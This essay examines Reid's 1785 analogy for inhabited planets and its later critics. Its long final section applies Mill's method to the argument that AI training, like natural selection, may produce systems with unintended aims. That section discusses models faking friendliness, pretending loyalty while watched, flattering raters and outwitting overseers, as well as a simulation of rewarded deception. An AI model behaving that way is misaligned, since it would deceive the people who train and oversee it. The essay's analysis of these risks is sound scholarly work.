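Thomas Reid made this argument in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), in a short chapter on analogy. Jonathan Bennett has put the essay that contains it into modern English as Reid's *Preliminary* (2006). Reid compared the earth with Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury, and listed what they have in common:

- They all go round the sun, though at different distances and in different times.
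- They all get their light from the sun.
- Some of them turn on their axes, and so must have day and night.
- Some have moons, which give them light when the sun is absent.
- They all move according to the same law of gravitation.

Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that these planets, like the earth, have living creatures, and that the analogy gave this "some probability". In his preface he called it quite probable, though he added that we know nothing about what the creatures are like. In the preface he also counted seven planets, including the earth. He therefore knew about Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781, but left it out of the comparison.

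Reid gave the planets as an example of things that really are alike, but he also warned that people tend to see more likeness than there is. Ancient anatomists, for example, made many mistakes because they seldom dissected human bodies and instead dissected the animals they thought most like us. Reid wrote that conclusions from analogy stand on "a slippery foundation", and that nobody should rely on them where there is more direct evidence. He most distrusted analogies between body and mind. Some philosophers had compared a person weighing motives to a pair of scales, and inferred that a hungry ass halfway between two equally tempting bundles of hay would starve. Reid replied that dead matter and a thinking being are too different to support any such inference.

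Reid's argument about the planets fits Mill's formula. The earth is the source case, each planet is a target case, and *m* is having inhabitants. Mill's chapter discusses the moon and then some unnamed planets, but it never mentions Reid. Later writers connected Reid's argument with Mill's chapter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the chapter for the argument, alongside textbooks by Robinson (1930), Stebbing (1933) and Copi (1961).

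### Reid's list after screening and grouping

Mill's first step is to strike out whatever we know has nothing to do with *m*. Moonlight is the best candidate, since animals on earth manage on moonless nights. But moons also raise tides, and in 1785 nobody could rule out a connection between tides and life, so having moons stays on the list. Gravity stays too, because it holds the air and the sea in place, but it is useless as evidence. Lifeless rocks are subject to it as well, and Blumson's system gives zero weight to a property that everything has.

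Some of the other resemblances overlap. The planets go round the sun because of gravity, so orbiting the sun and being subject to gravity count as one resemblance. Day and night result from sunlight and rotation, so they add nothing once we have listed both. That leaves three resemblances that might support Reid's argument: sunlight, rotation and moons.

Not every planet had all three. In 1785 astronomers knew of moons around only two of Reid's five planets, Jupiter and Saturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Reid's argument as a comparison between the earth and Mars, and lists Mars's moons among the known similarities. But Asaph Hall didn't discover those moons until 1877, so Reid can't have had them in mind.

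Reid also passed over some large differences. He mentioned that the planets are at different distances from the sun, but not how much this affects the light and heat they receive. Both fall with the square of the distance, so Saturn, which is nearly ten times as far from the sun as the earth is, gets about a ninetieth as much. *William Whewell, the Plurality of Worlds, and the Modern Solar System* (Crowe 2016) notes that scientists fully understood this law for light and heat only in the early nineteenth century. Still, anyone in 1785 could have worked out that Saturn is much darker than the earth.

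Newton had already published other differences. Crowe reproduces figures from the third edition of Newton's *Principia* that put the earth's density at more than four times Jupiter's and about six times Saturn's. They also imply that a person would weigh more than twice as much on Jupiter as on the earth.

| Planet | Agreements left from Reid's list | Differences an astronomer could have listed in 1785 |
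|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Sunlight | Seven times as much sunlight; much smaller; no known moon |
| Venus | Sunlight; rotation (period disputed) | Twice as much sunlight; no known moon |
| Mars | Sunlight; rotation in a little over 24 hours | Less than half the sunlight; half the diameter; no known moon |
| Jupiter | Sunlight; rotation; moons | A twenty-fifth of the sunlight; 11 times the diameter; a quarter of the density; double the weight; a ten-hour day |
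| Saturn | Sunlight; moons | A ninetieth of the sunlight; nine times the diameter; a sixth of the density; a ring |

In every row there are at least as many differences as agreements. This count doesn't mean much, because some of the differences also follow from others. For example, things weigh more on Jupiter because of its size and density. But there is certainly no clear balance in Reid's favour.

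Animals on earth plainly depend on air, water, a bearable temperature, and land or sea to live in. Asking about these four things for each of five planets gives 20 questions, though these don't cover everything that was unknown about the planets. We can't answer any of the 20 from Reid's list, and the astronomers of his day had tentative answers to about four. They took Jupiter's changing belts for clouds, which suggested air. During Venus's transit across the sun in 1761, some observers saw a glow around the planet that also suggested air. In 1784 Herschel reported an atmosphere on Mars, and white spots at its poles that he took for snow.

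So about 16 of the 20 questions were unanswered, including the most important ones. By Mill's rule, Reid's argument was weak at best. His phrase "some probability" was about right if it meant a very low probability, but his preface claimed too much.

### Mill's verdict on the planets with air

Mill made a better case than Reid. The planets he had in mind have an atmosphere and clouds, and "consequently water (or some fluid analogous to it)", and they showed strong signs of snow near their poles. Their average temperatures were very different from ours, but some parts of them were possibly no hotter or colder than places on earth where people live. He weighed these resemblances against differences in average light and heat, speed of rotation, density and gravity, which he called "circumstances of a secondary kind".

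Air, clouds and snow, the resemblances to Earth that Mill lists, are more useful than Reid's because the moon lacks them, so they might help us tell an inhabited body from a barren one. Reid's resemblances are no help with this because the moon also gets sunlight, turns on its axis and obeys gravity.

Mill thought that the known facts, on balance, clearly favoured inhabitants, but under his rule they carried only the "trifling weight" discussed earlier because they were so few. As long as nobody could observe or experiment further, he thought such speculations were fit only for "the pleasant exercise of imagination".

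### Whewell, Brewster and the same set of facts

The question was publicly disputed in the 1850s. William Whewell, the Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, attacked the belief in inhabited planets in an anonymous book, *The Plurality of Worlds* (1853). The Scottish physicist David Brewster had accepted the book for review, expecting to agree with it. It surprised him so much that he wrote a book in reply, *More Worlds Than One* (1854), defending what he called "the creed of the philosopher and the hope of the Christian".

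Whewell began with the moon, which gets as much sunlight as the earth, but where astronomers had found no air or water and no sign of the changes that forests or cities would cause. He argued that we can examine only two bodies closely, and one has life while the other has none, so we can't assume that a third is like the earth. This is an example of what Mill called conflicting analogies, and it removes most of the support that Reid's list seemed to give.

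Whewell took a second argument from geology. The earth had gone round the sun, turned on its axis and had a moon for ages before there were any people, so these features can't be enough to produce intelligent beings, even on the earth. The geologist Hugh Miller thought Whewell had pressed this too far, and replied in *Geology Versus Astronomy* that it affects only when the planets are inhabited, since they may have rational inhabitants in the remote future. That is true, but it gives up Reid's conclusion, which was about the planets as they are now. Brewster made a similar retreat when he said that the planets were either inhabited or "in a state of preparation".

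Whewell then went through the planets one at a time. He inferred from Jupiter's low density that it might be a ball of water, perhaps with a few cinders at the centre. Its flattened shape and cloudy belts fitted this idea. He could imagine only boneless, pulpy creatures living there, under strong gravity and with a twenty-fifth of our sunlight. He thought Saturn even less suitable for life because it was hardly denser than cork. He found no sign of air or water on Venus, and he considered Mercury far too hot. He made a partial exception for Mars, which seemed to have continents, seas and polar snow and has a day about as long as ours, but he thought life there was no more than possible.

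Brewster had an answer to each difficulty. A planet's temperature depends on its air and its internal heat as well as on its distance from the sun, just as a mountain top is colder than the valley below. Creatures on Jupiter could have larger pupils to make up for the dim light. He calculated that a man who weighs 150 pounds on earth would weigh 312 pounds on Jupiter, no more than some people weigh here. (His own figures actually give about 357 pounds.) In any case, he thought, the inhabitants needn't look like us. They might have one eye or a hundred, and live in underground cities warmed by central fires.

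This last reply weakens Brewster's own argument. He wanted to dismiss Jupiter's great differences from the earth but keep its resemblances as evidence of life there. If life can take any form and needs none of the conditions it has on earth, the differences don't count against life on Jupiter, but the resemblances don't count in favour of it either, because such life is no likelier where the earth's conditions are present.

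Some of the resemblances Reid listed were also false. He gave Mercury and Venus days of almost exactly 24 hours and called the likeness "very striking". Radar measurements in the 1960s showed that Mercury takes 59 Earth days to rotate once and Venus takes 243. Under Mill's rule, only ascertained resemblances count, and nobody had reliably ascertained this one.

Other defenders of inhabited planets counted one resemblance many times. Miller, in *Essays, Literary and Scientific*, argued that discoveries since the seventeenth century had strengthened the analogy, partly because astronomers by then knew of eight moons around Saturn instead of five, and eight around Uranus. But if having a moon is one resemblance, three more moons around Saturn don't add three more resemblances, unless there is some reason to think that life depends on the number of moons.

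By 1853, new knowledge had somewhat weakened the case for inhabited planets. Astronomers had much better evidence that the moon has no air, and geologists had shown how long the earth had existed without people. But the figures for density had been in print since Newton. As Crowe points out, the astronomer John Herschel, William's son, gave most of the relevant numbers in his *Treatise on Astronomy* (1833), including a density for Saturn close to that of cork. Herschel still believed in inhabited planets, and took the numbers as evidence of how many different ways of living a benevolent God had provided for. Whewell himself had supported the belief in 1827 and 1833.

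The two sides therefore disagreed less about the facts than about what to expect before looking at them. If nobody lived on Jupiter, Brewster asked, "for what purpose could so gigantic a world have been framed"? Someone who is sure that God would not waste a planet starts with a very high probability of inhabitants, and even large differences from Earth will lower it only a little. Mill's rule can't settle such a dispute, because it covers only the evidence from resemblance. On that evidence alone, Whewell had the stronger case for every planet except Mars, where the facts were more evenly balanced.

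Most of Whewell's contemporaries disagreed with him. Crowe judges that Whewell lost the debate over his book but that his side had prevailed by 1915, when astronomers no longer believed in intelligent beings elsewhere in the solar system. Whewell had also proposed that life is possible only in a narrow "temperate zone" around the sun, which Crowe considers essentially the same as today's "habitable zone". David Darling's *Whewell, William (1794–1866)* adds that later astronomers confirmed Whewell's suggestion that Jupiter and Saturn are not solid, though they rejected some of his views about stars and galaxies.

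### The five planets as we know them now

Spacecraft have visited all five of Reid's planets, and we can now answer most of the questions that were open in 1785. The temperatures and pressures below are approximate. Jupiter and Saturn have no surface, so their temperatures are for the level where the pressure equals sea-level pressure on earth.

| Planet | Temperature | Pressure | Water | Surface |
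|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 430°C by day, −180°C at night | Almost none | Ice in polar craters that sunlight never reaches | Rock |
| Venus | 465°C | 90 times the earth's | A trace of vapour | Rock |
| Mars | −60°C on average | Under 1% of the earth's | Ice; rivers and lakes over three billion years ago | Rock and dust |
| Jupiter | −110°C, rising with depth | Rises with depth to millions of times the earth's | Vapour and cloud | None |
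| Saturn | −140°C, rising with depth | Rises with depth to millions of times the earth's | Vapour and cloud | None |

The most important change is in the column for water. In 1785 nobody knew whether any of the five planets had seas, though the white spots on Mars gave some basis for guessing. We now know that none of them has lasting liquid water on its surface, and every known living thing needs liquid water, so the entry has moved from unknown to difference for all five. Temperature has become a difference for Mercury, Venus and nearly all of Mars, and the lack of any ground is a difference for Jupiter and Saturn. Only a few unknowns have become agreements, such as the solid ground of the three inner planets.

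Venus shows that a single resemblance may be weak evidence. Brewster was right that it has an atmosphere, which Whewell doubted. But Brewster thought that the atmosphere would moderate the sun's heat, whereas its carbon dioxide traps so much heat that Venus is hotter than Mercury. Mill's inference from clouds to water also failed, because the clouds are mostly sulphuric acid, though he had sensibly allowed for a "fluid analogous to it". About 50 kilometres up, the temperature and pressure are close to those on the earth's surface, and a few scientists have wondered whether microbes could live there. In 2020 one team reported phosphine, a gas that microbes produce on earth, in the clouds, but others have disputed the detection.

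Mars is still the best candidate of the five, as Whewell thought. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into a rock called Cheyava Falls, in an ancient river valley that once fed a lake. The rock is a mudstone that contains organic carbon and has small spots with dark rims. Joel Hurowitz and his colleagues on the rover's team reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the spots contain two iron minerals, probably vivianite and greigite. On earth, microbes often help form these minerals in mud when they use iron and sulphate to get energy from organic matter.

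NASA calls this a potential biosignature, something that life might have made but that needs more study. Chemistry without life can also produce both minerals. One such process for making greigite needs a lot of heat, and the rock shows no sign of having been that hot, but the team could not rule out every other process. To learn much more, scientists would have to examine the sample in laboratories on Earth, and it is still on Mars.

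The case for past life on Mars is also an argument from analogy, comparing the rock with mud on earth. It is much stronger than Reid's because the rock and the mud share features that we know microbes can cause. Its conclusion is also more modest, since the rock might show that Mars had microbes billions of years ago, whereas Reid inferred that the planets have "various orders of living creatures" now. Nobody has found anything alive on any of the five planets.

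Reid's list of resemblances has grown stronger since 1785. Astronomers have confirmed that all five planets rotate and found that three of them, not two, have moons. All five still get their light from the sun and obey the same law of gravitation. Judged by that list alone, the argument is stronger now than when Reid made it, but it fails because of properties that he didn't list and mostly couldn't have known.

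Mill's verdict was reasonable because he took account of his third quantity, the extent of what is unknown. He had no way of discovering that Venus was hot enough to melt lead, but he could see how little anyone knew about the planets, and he reduced his confidence to match. Brewster wrote that analogy "compelled us to believe" in inhabited planets, and he could say so only by ignoring how little was known. Mill did make one avoidable mistake in calling average heat a secondary matter. He knew that it determines whether water is ice, liquid or steam, and that animals on earth can't live without water.

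Today, many of the scientists looking for life beyond the earth are more interested in two moons than in most of Reid's planets. Spacecraft evidence indicates that Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus have salty oceans under their ice. Hardly any sunlight can reach those oceans, so they lack one of the few useful resemblances on Reid's list. But they have liquid water, which matters more than anything he listed. Reid mentioned moons only as a source of light at night.

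## A worked case: natural selection and the training of AI systems

Reid knew of only one inhabited planet when he argued that there were others. People who wonder what very capable AI systems will want also have only one earlier case to reason from, because natural selection was the only process known to have produced general intelligence before AI. Some people take its history as a warning. Selection favoured ancestors who had many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training may likewise produce AI systems that want something other than what their developers trained them for.

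Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought this argument to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In Mill's formula, the source case is natural selection and the humans it produced, and the target case is AI training and the systems it produces.

### How the two processes work

An AI model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions. Developers usually set the weights by gradient descent. Suppose a tiny model predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a single weight, which starts at 2. For a ride of 4 kilometres it predicts £8, but the fare was £12. A higher weight would have given a smaller error, so the training program raises it slightly, perhaps to 2.3, which changes the prediction to £9.20. The program repeats this with thousands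 of other rides until the errors are small. In a large model, the program calculates for every weight at once whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and by how much, then adjusts them all slightly.

Chatbots run on language models, which first learn to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then adjust the model's weights, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Nobody writes a set of rules that makes the model helpful.

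Natural selection involves no calculation. If rabbits with longer legs escape more foxes and have more young, and the young inherit their parents' leg length, long legs become more common. Mutations keep adding new variants. Over many generations, small changes like these produced eyes, wings and the human brain.

### From contraception to AI

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why people have any motive besides spreading their genes. Part of the answer is that nobody understood how inherited traits affect reproductive success until less than two centuries ago, so earlier people could hardly have had reproductive success as their goal. Our ancestors had appetites and attachments instead, and these usually led to children.

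The same appetite can lead to different behavior when circumstances change. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Soares gave the example of a taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat well but now leads people to eat inventions like Oreos and Doritos. He expects something similar of AI. A model might acquire drives that make it helpful during training, and later find ways to satisfy them that help nobody.

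The comparison with evolution is only part of the book's case. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that the link between what people train a system for and what it ends up wanting is complicated and hard to predict. They add that some of the resulting oddities will appear only after a system has reflected on its aims or built other systems, when it may be too late to correct them. Someone could accept the comparison and still doubt these further claims, which need their own evidence.

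### Fixing the inferred property

People on both sides often leave *m* vague. It could mean that a system's aims differ in some way from what the process selected for, or that these aims lead to disaster. The first is much easier to establish, and it doesn't imply the second. For example, a nurse who took the job for the salary may look after patients very well.

Here *m* has two parts: the product's aims differ from what the process selected for, and in new circumstances those aims lead it to act against what the process selected for. If this is true of humans, then it can happen. We need the analogy only to argue that it will probably happen with AI.

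Some writers also conclude from human history that AI systems will at some point suddenly become much more capable. Such a jump would have different causes from *m*, so the argument for it needs its own list of agreements and differences.

### Are humans a failure of selection?

The first part of *m* is plainly true of humans. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, and few men do.

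The second part is in dispute. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are an enormous success by any reasonable measure, such as the number of copies of our genes. There are over eight billion of us and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. But women in more than half the world's countries now have too few children to keep the population steady in the long run. Nobody knows whether this will last. If the wish for a large family is partly inherited, people who have it will become more common.

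Contraception is also less of a break with the past than it seems. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraceptives, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Humans never evolved a simple wish for as many children as possible.

A deeper objection is that it isn't clear what selection was *for*. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the optimist Simplicia points out to the pessimist Doomimir that we say a farmer breeds cows for milk, although we could say he breeds them for fitness, since the cows that give the most milk have the most calves. If we describe nature as we describe the farmer, selection bred people to find mates, hunt, gather food, make allies and avoid disease. People still want to do most of these things, so on this description there is little mismatch.

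A participant in the online debate *Are humans misaligned with evolution* treats culture as a second layer of things that copy themselves, evolving alongside genes but much faster. A childless teacher may pass on many ideas and no genes, so whether she counts as a failure depends on whether we are talking about genes or culture.

Replying to the general objection in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares had agreed that evolution can't want anything and that there is no clear answer to what it would have wanted from us. This didn't reassure him, because an AI might dismiss our wishes just as easily as we dismiss evolution's. That may be true of AI, but his concession weakens the source case, because humans can't have departed from what selection was for if there is no fact about what it was for.

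A defender would do better to accept Simplicia's description of selection and apply it to AI too. If people still want the particular things that selection favoured, AI systems may come to want the particular things that training rewards, such as answers that raters like. Developers want answers that are good for people, but raters sometimes like flattery. Training could then work as Simplicia describes and still produce a system with the wrong aims.

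### The two columns

Mill's first step is to leave out whatever has no bearing on *m*. Both sides can agree that it hardly matters here that brains are made of cells and computers of silicon. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against general comparisons between AI and living things. They say the trouble comes from how different gradient descent is from natural selection, not from how transistors differ from biochemicals.

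They also state the main resemblance, that both processes blindly adjust something internal to get a required outward behaviour. Both proceed in many small steps, and neither leaves an explanation of how the result works. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, nobody can predict how people will behave by reading their DNA, and engineers know even less about how a model's weights affect its behaviour. Doomimir adds that evolution, like AI training, produced a general intelligence. Soares's junk food example depends on another resemblance, that what each process produces later meets situations in which the process never tested it.

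Many of the differences come from the genome. Genes build a brain, which then learns for itself, whereas gradient descent sets a model's weights directly. The human genome also holds much less data than a large model. Yudkowsky and Soares put it at three billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Selection could add only a handful of bits of information to the genome in each generation, while gradient descent adjusts all of a model's weights with every batch of text.

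Other differences arise because people run the training. They choose the data and rewards, and they can inspect and retrain a model. Quintin Pope illustrated this difference in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* with the example of ice cream. There was none in the ancestral environment, so evolution couldn't select against wanting it, but developers can correct a model when they see it doing something wrong. Pope also noted that a model learns about human values during training, while our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness.

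| Agreements | Differences |
|---|---|
| Selection by outward results | Genes build a brain that learns; training sets the weights directly |
| Many small changes | Small genome; enormous number of weights |
| Nobody designs or fully understands the resulting mechanism | Little information gained per generation; much more per training step |
| Highly capable product | People choose the data and the rewards |
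| Product meets situations the process never tested | People can inspect and retrain the product |
| | Product learns about its trainers' values |

That makes five agreements and six differences, but many of them overlap. The first three agreements all describe a blind search that selects by results. The last two overlap because a capable product creates new situations for itself, as people did when they invented contraceptives. The first three differences arise because selection has to work through genes. The last three arise because people run the training process, including choosing the text from which a model learns about human values.

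| How we group the list | Agreements | Differences | Share that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Group only the differences | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Group only the agreements | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Group both | 2 | 2 | 50% |

A supporter who consolidates only the differences gets odds of five to two that *m* is true of AI, while a critic who consolidates only the agreements gets three to one against. Neither has to invent or omit any facts, but treating both columns alike gives a tie.

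People can also add to the list of resemblances. One answer in the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* points out that arms races are common in evolution and that people who design inputs to fool AI models usually beat those who defend the models. This resemblance is real and suggests that the comparison is useful for more than predicting *m*, but it has no obvious connection with what a system ends up wanting.

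The tie means that counting can't decide whether AI has *m*, not that the chance is 50%. We have to ask whether *m* depends on blind search and high capability, which the two cases share, or on genes and the absence of anyone in charge, which are found only in natural selection.

### The claim that the differences do not matter

Doomimir admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but he doesn't think the differences are "relevant to the morals I draw". In Mill's terms, he claims that the agreements are material, so that everything important to the question depends on them. Mill put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a property from the list, so Doomimir has to show that blind search for a capable system tends to produce *m* regardless of the data or whether anyone supervises the search.

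Good results in training don't guarantee that an AI model has good aims. A model that aims to help people and one that aims to win their approval behave the same way wherever helping people wins approval, so training based only on behaviour can't distinguish them. They may behave very differently once there is an easier way to win approval.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't depend on evolution, which merely illustrates it. It also shows only that training *can* go wrong. To show that it *probably* will, we would need to know which of the two models training is more likely to produce.

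Simplicia answers with a case in which training produced what it was meant to. Researchers trained a network on a kind of clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two, and found from its inner workings that it had learned a real method of doing such sums. The training was a blind search, guided by results and made in many small steps, so those features alone are not enough to produce *m*. Doomimir could point out that a network that only adds isn't very capable and has no aims. But if he includes capability among the conditions, evolution is his only example.

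His actual reply weakens his own position, because it implies that the differences he dismissed are relevant. He accepts that a program selected for getting such sums right would probably get larger sums right too. But he says this depends on the training examples, the later cases and the method of search, and so doesn't show that training works in general. If he is right, whether a system has *m* depends on those three things, and natural selection differs from AI training in all of them.

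Doomimir's better argument is that good aims are a very small target. If a future worth having requires getting 100 bits of information about a system's goals right, chance would achieve this about once in 10³⁰ tries, as often as 100 coins would all land heads. He thinks current methods supply only a few of the bits. Simplicia suspects the target is more forgiving, just as a reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play with a few wrong lines would still keep most of what was good about it.

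Training examples contain far more than 100 bits in total, which is enough information, but some of it has to distinguish a wish to help from a wish for approval. If every example rewards both, a billion examples won't distinguish them any better than ten, though they can make some third explanation less likely. Simplicia's advantage is that developers can look for examples in which helping and winning approval require different behavior, which natural selection could never do.

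### What the mathematics adds

The likeness between the two processes can be made exact. Suppose half of a population of rabbits have legs 1 centimetre shorter than average and half have legs 1 centimetre longer, and that young rabbits inherit leg length exactly. The short-legged rabbits leave 1.9 young each and the long-legged ones 2.1. A hundred of each kind then leave 190 short-legged and 210 long-legged young, so the average leg length rises by 20/400, or 0.05 centimetres. In general, when the variations are small,

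change in the average = variance × slope ÷ average number of young

where the slope is the number of extra young for each extra centimetre of leg. Here that is 1 × 0.1 ÷ 2, which is also 0.05. Gradient descent likewise moves each weight by a step proportional to a slope, in that case the slope of the error.

Jacob Buckman states in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Computers calculate the gradient directly by backpropagation, which he describes as a vastly more efficient way to get the same update.

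The assumptions matter because real traits are often linked. If long-legged rabbits also tend to have thin fur, selection for long legs will thin the fur too, even if thinner fur does some harm. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates the slope for each weight separately.

Even where the equation holds exactly, it describes only how the adjusted quantities change, whether they are genes or weights and whatever counts as success. It applies equally to a dog breeder's kennel and to the model that predicts taxi fares, which has no wants. So the equation confirms that both processes are searches by results, which was already on the list, but it doesn't show that *m* follows from this resemblance.

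Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, argue instead that a new network contains a large supply of random patterns of weights, and gradient descent strengthens the useful ones. Unlike mutation in nature, it never renews the supply. They also stress that a genome encodes the processes by which cells build a body, rather than a blueprint of the body. In one experiment, a change in the regulation of a fly's genes produced fairly complete eye-like structures on its wings. A small change to the genes can therefore have a large effect on the animal, so the route from genes to behaviour is very different from setting a single weight.

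Two papers of 2026 model what happens when a process selects for the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, consider a population that faces one of two conditions in each generation. We can think of a plant that produces some seeds suited to wet years and some suited to dry ones, where the unsuited seeds all die. If a fraction *p* of years are wet, the plant's descendants multiply fastest when the same fraction of its seeds suit wet years. If the actual fraction is *f*, the growth lost in each generation is

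*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose 70% of years are wet and 65% of the seeds suit wet years. The loss is only 0.006, or about 0.6% per generation. Now suppose someone tries to improve the plant by generating variants and keeping those that score best, but the scoring wrongly assumes that half the years are wet. Scores rise as the fraction of seeds suited to wet years falls towards 50%, while the loss grows to 0.08. Lo and Zhao prove that in such cases generating more variants only gets the population to the wrong target faster. Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on how many seeds actually survive.

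Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models that carry "beliefs". Each belief has a test score and a true value to the world, and models that score well are copied more often. About 35% of the beliefs in the final population scored well but did harm when scores had no correlation with true value, and none did when the correlation was perfect. At a correlation of 0.8, the outcome still varied from run to run. Deception fell significantly without a loss of test scores only when Eicher combined mutation, better evaluators and tests that changed. Eicher assumed that some harmful beliefs score well, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how common they are in real models.

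These 2026 results support the worry about raters who like flattery, but they don't confirm the evolution argument's worry about contraception. In both papers, the people in charge measure the wrong thing, and the process produces what they measured. In the evolution argument, natural selection measures reproduction without error and still produces creatures that want something else.

### Differences that might make matters worse

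Mill held that a known difference counts against *m*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the main difference here, how much each process can store, makes AI more dangerous. In their example, our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, and the simplest way for it to build someone who looks like a good friend is to build someone who is one. Gradient descent can store a huge number of patterns of conversation, so it doesn't need this shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model can learn to imitate friendliness without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

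The argument has the right form, because a difference can make a conclusion more likely, as the warmth of ancient Mars did. But the argument depends on how strongly training favours simple solutions. Simplicia says that neural networks can deal with new cases only because they are biased towards simple functions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is some such bias, but think it is much weaker than in natural selection. If being friendly is simpler than faking it in every situation, and the bias is strong, training would find real friendliness.

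The same difference also gives developers more control. Natural selection was like a teacher who tells pupils only whether they passed the year, while training is more like one who marks every line of their work. Simplicia argues that such dense supervision leaves much less room for odd drives. That is true of the model's behaviour in training, but less clearly true of the reasons behind the behaviour, which the teacher doesn't see.

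The argument about friendship also uses the source case selectively. Humans are evidence that selection can produce creatures whose aims drift away from reproduction and who care about one another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to share the drift but not the care, which is consistent because they give a specific reason why care depended on a small genome. *Human Values Are Contingent* adds that friendship is a distant echo of our ancestors' need for allies in a tribe, and that even curiosity wasn't inevitable. But a critic can likewise give specific reasons why the drift depended on the absence of anyone who could supervise it. Both explanations are uncertain, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how these traits evolved.

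The critics' point that a model learns about its trainers' values also has a weakness, which is that a creature can understand a goal without adopting it. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but they knew what grandchildren were. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have served almost as well as wanting fitness itself, yet selection didn't make that their strongest desire. The critics can answer that selection had no simple way to attach a desire to an idea that each child had to learn, while gradient descent can adjust a model's ideas and behaviour together. That difference makes it easier to give a model the right aim, but doesn't show that any particular training has done so.

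### Breeding and growing up as rival comparisons

If the trouble with natural selection is that nobody directed it, selective breeding looks like a better source case. Simplicia points to dogs, which people have bred to be loyal. She expects that dogs also bred for intelligence would stay roughly loyal and friendly even as they became smarter than us. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly thinks that humans carefully bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would probably keep those traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond it.

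Doomimir replies with cases in which breeding went wrong. When people bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less. When they selected insects for living in small groups, they got insects that ate larvae rather than having fewer young.

The hen example is more informative than either side's general claims. A hen can come out ahead in a shared coop by laying more eggs or by bullying the others, and the breeders' count didn't distinguish the two. Breeders later selected whole cages by total output and got calmer hens. Both processes were breeding, so the different result came from what the breeders measured. This suggests that *m* depends less on the kind of process than on whether the test rewards something the breeder doesn't want.

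A defender of the evolution argument can accept this and ask how anyone could know that a test covers everything important. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so their eyesight creates no selection pressure for tigers to be a colour other than bright orange. Developers may similarly fail to notice some traits of an AI system, and so not select against them. Unlike dog breeders, who start with an animal whose habits people have known for thousands of years, AI developers start with random weights and may not know where to look.

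Breeding also works through genes, so it shares half of the differences between natural selection and AI training. Gradient descent may be closer to learning within a lifetime, which strengthens and weakens connections in one brain. The question posted as *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that natural selection shaped the brain's structure, starting state and way of learning, which programmers choose in AI, and that gradient descent does what learning does afterwards. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* criticises a different mapping, in which a learning algorithm that edits a program for playing Pac-Man corresponds to evolution, and the program corresponds to the brain.

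Pope draws a strong conclusion from this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023): the different behaviour of ancient and modern humans shows nothing about how one trained system will act in new circumstances. He treats them as two separate training runs, because each of us starts with a fresh brain and learns in the modern world. He therefore rejects the common claim that evolution trained humans in one environment and that they now live in another.

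He is right about much of the difference between us and our ancestors, but some examples don't fit. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. Once they had this option, their existing aims led to fewer births without any new upbringing, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

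Learning within a lifetime doesn't clearly lack *m* either. The brain has circuits that reward some experiences more than others, and if learning simply made us want reward, everyone who knew about heroin would want to take it. Most people don't, because they have come to care about their work, their families and much else. Their aims differ from the signal that trained them, and we are glad of it. An AI system whose aims differed from its training signal in the same way might be admirable or dangerous, depending on what it cared about.

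| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning within a lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Genes | Connections in a brain | Weights |
| Does someone choose what to reward? | No | Yes | Partly; the brain's own rewards are inherited | Yes |
| Can someone watch and correct? | No | Yes | Yes, for parents and teachers | Yes |
| Could the product outwit whoever is in charge? | Nobody is in charge | No | Sometimes | Perhaps by a wide margin |

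None of the three source cases matches AI training in every row. Breeding and upbringing are closer to it in the two middle rows, and the features in those rows give developers a chance to prevent *m*. But these two more hopeful comparisons are weakest in the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. A breeder doesn't have to worry that a spaniel is only pretending to be loyal while he is watching, and a child who fools her parents soon meets other adults as clever as she is.

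### A sudden jump in capability

Human abilities grew slowly for millions of years, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft within a few thousand years. Some writers expect AI to make a similar leap, which they call a "sharp left turn", and fear that methods of controlling it will fail at the same moment. Pope's essay is mainly a reply to them.

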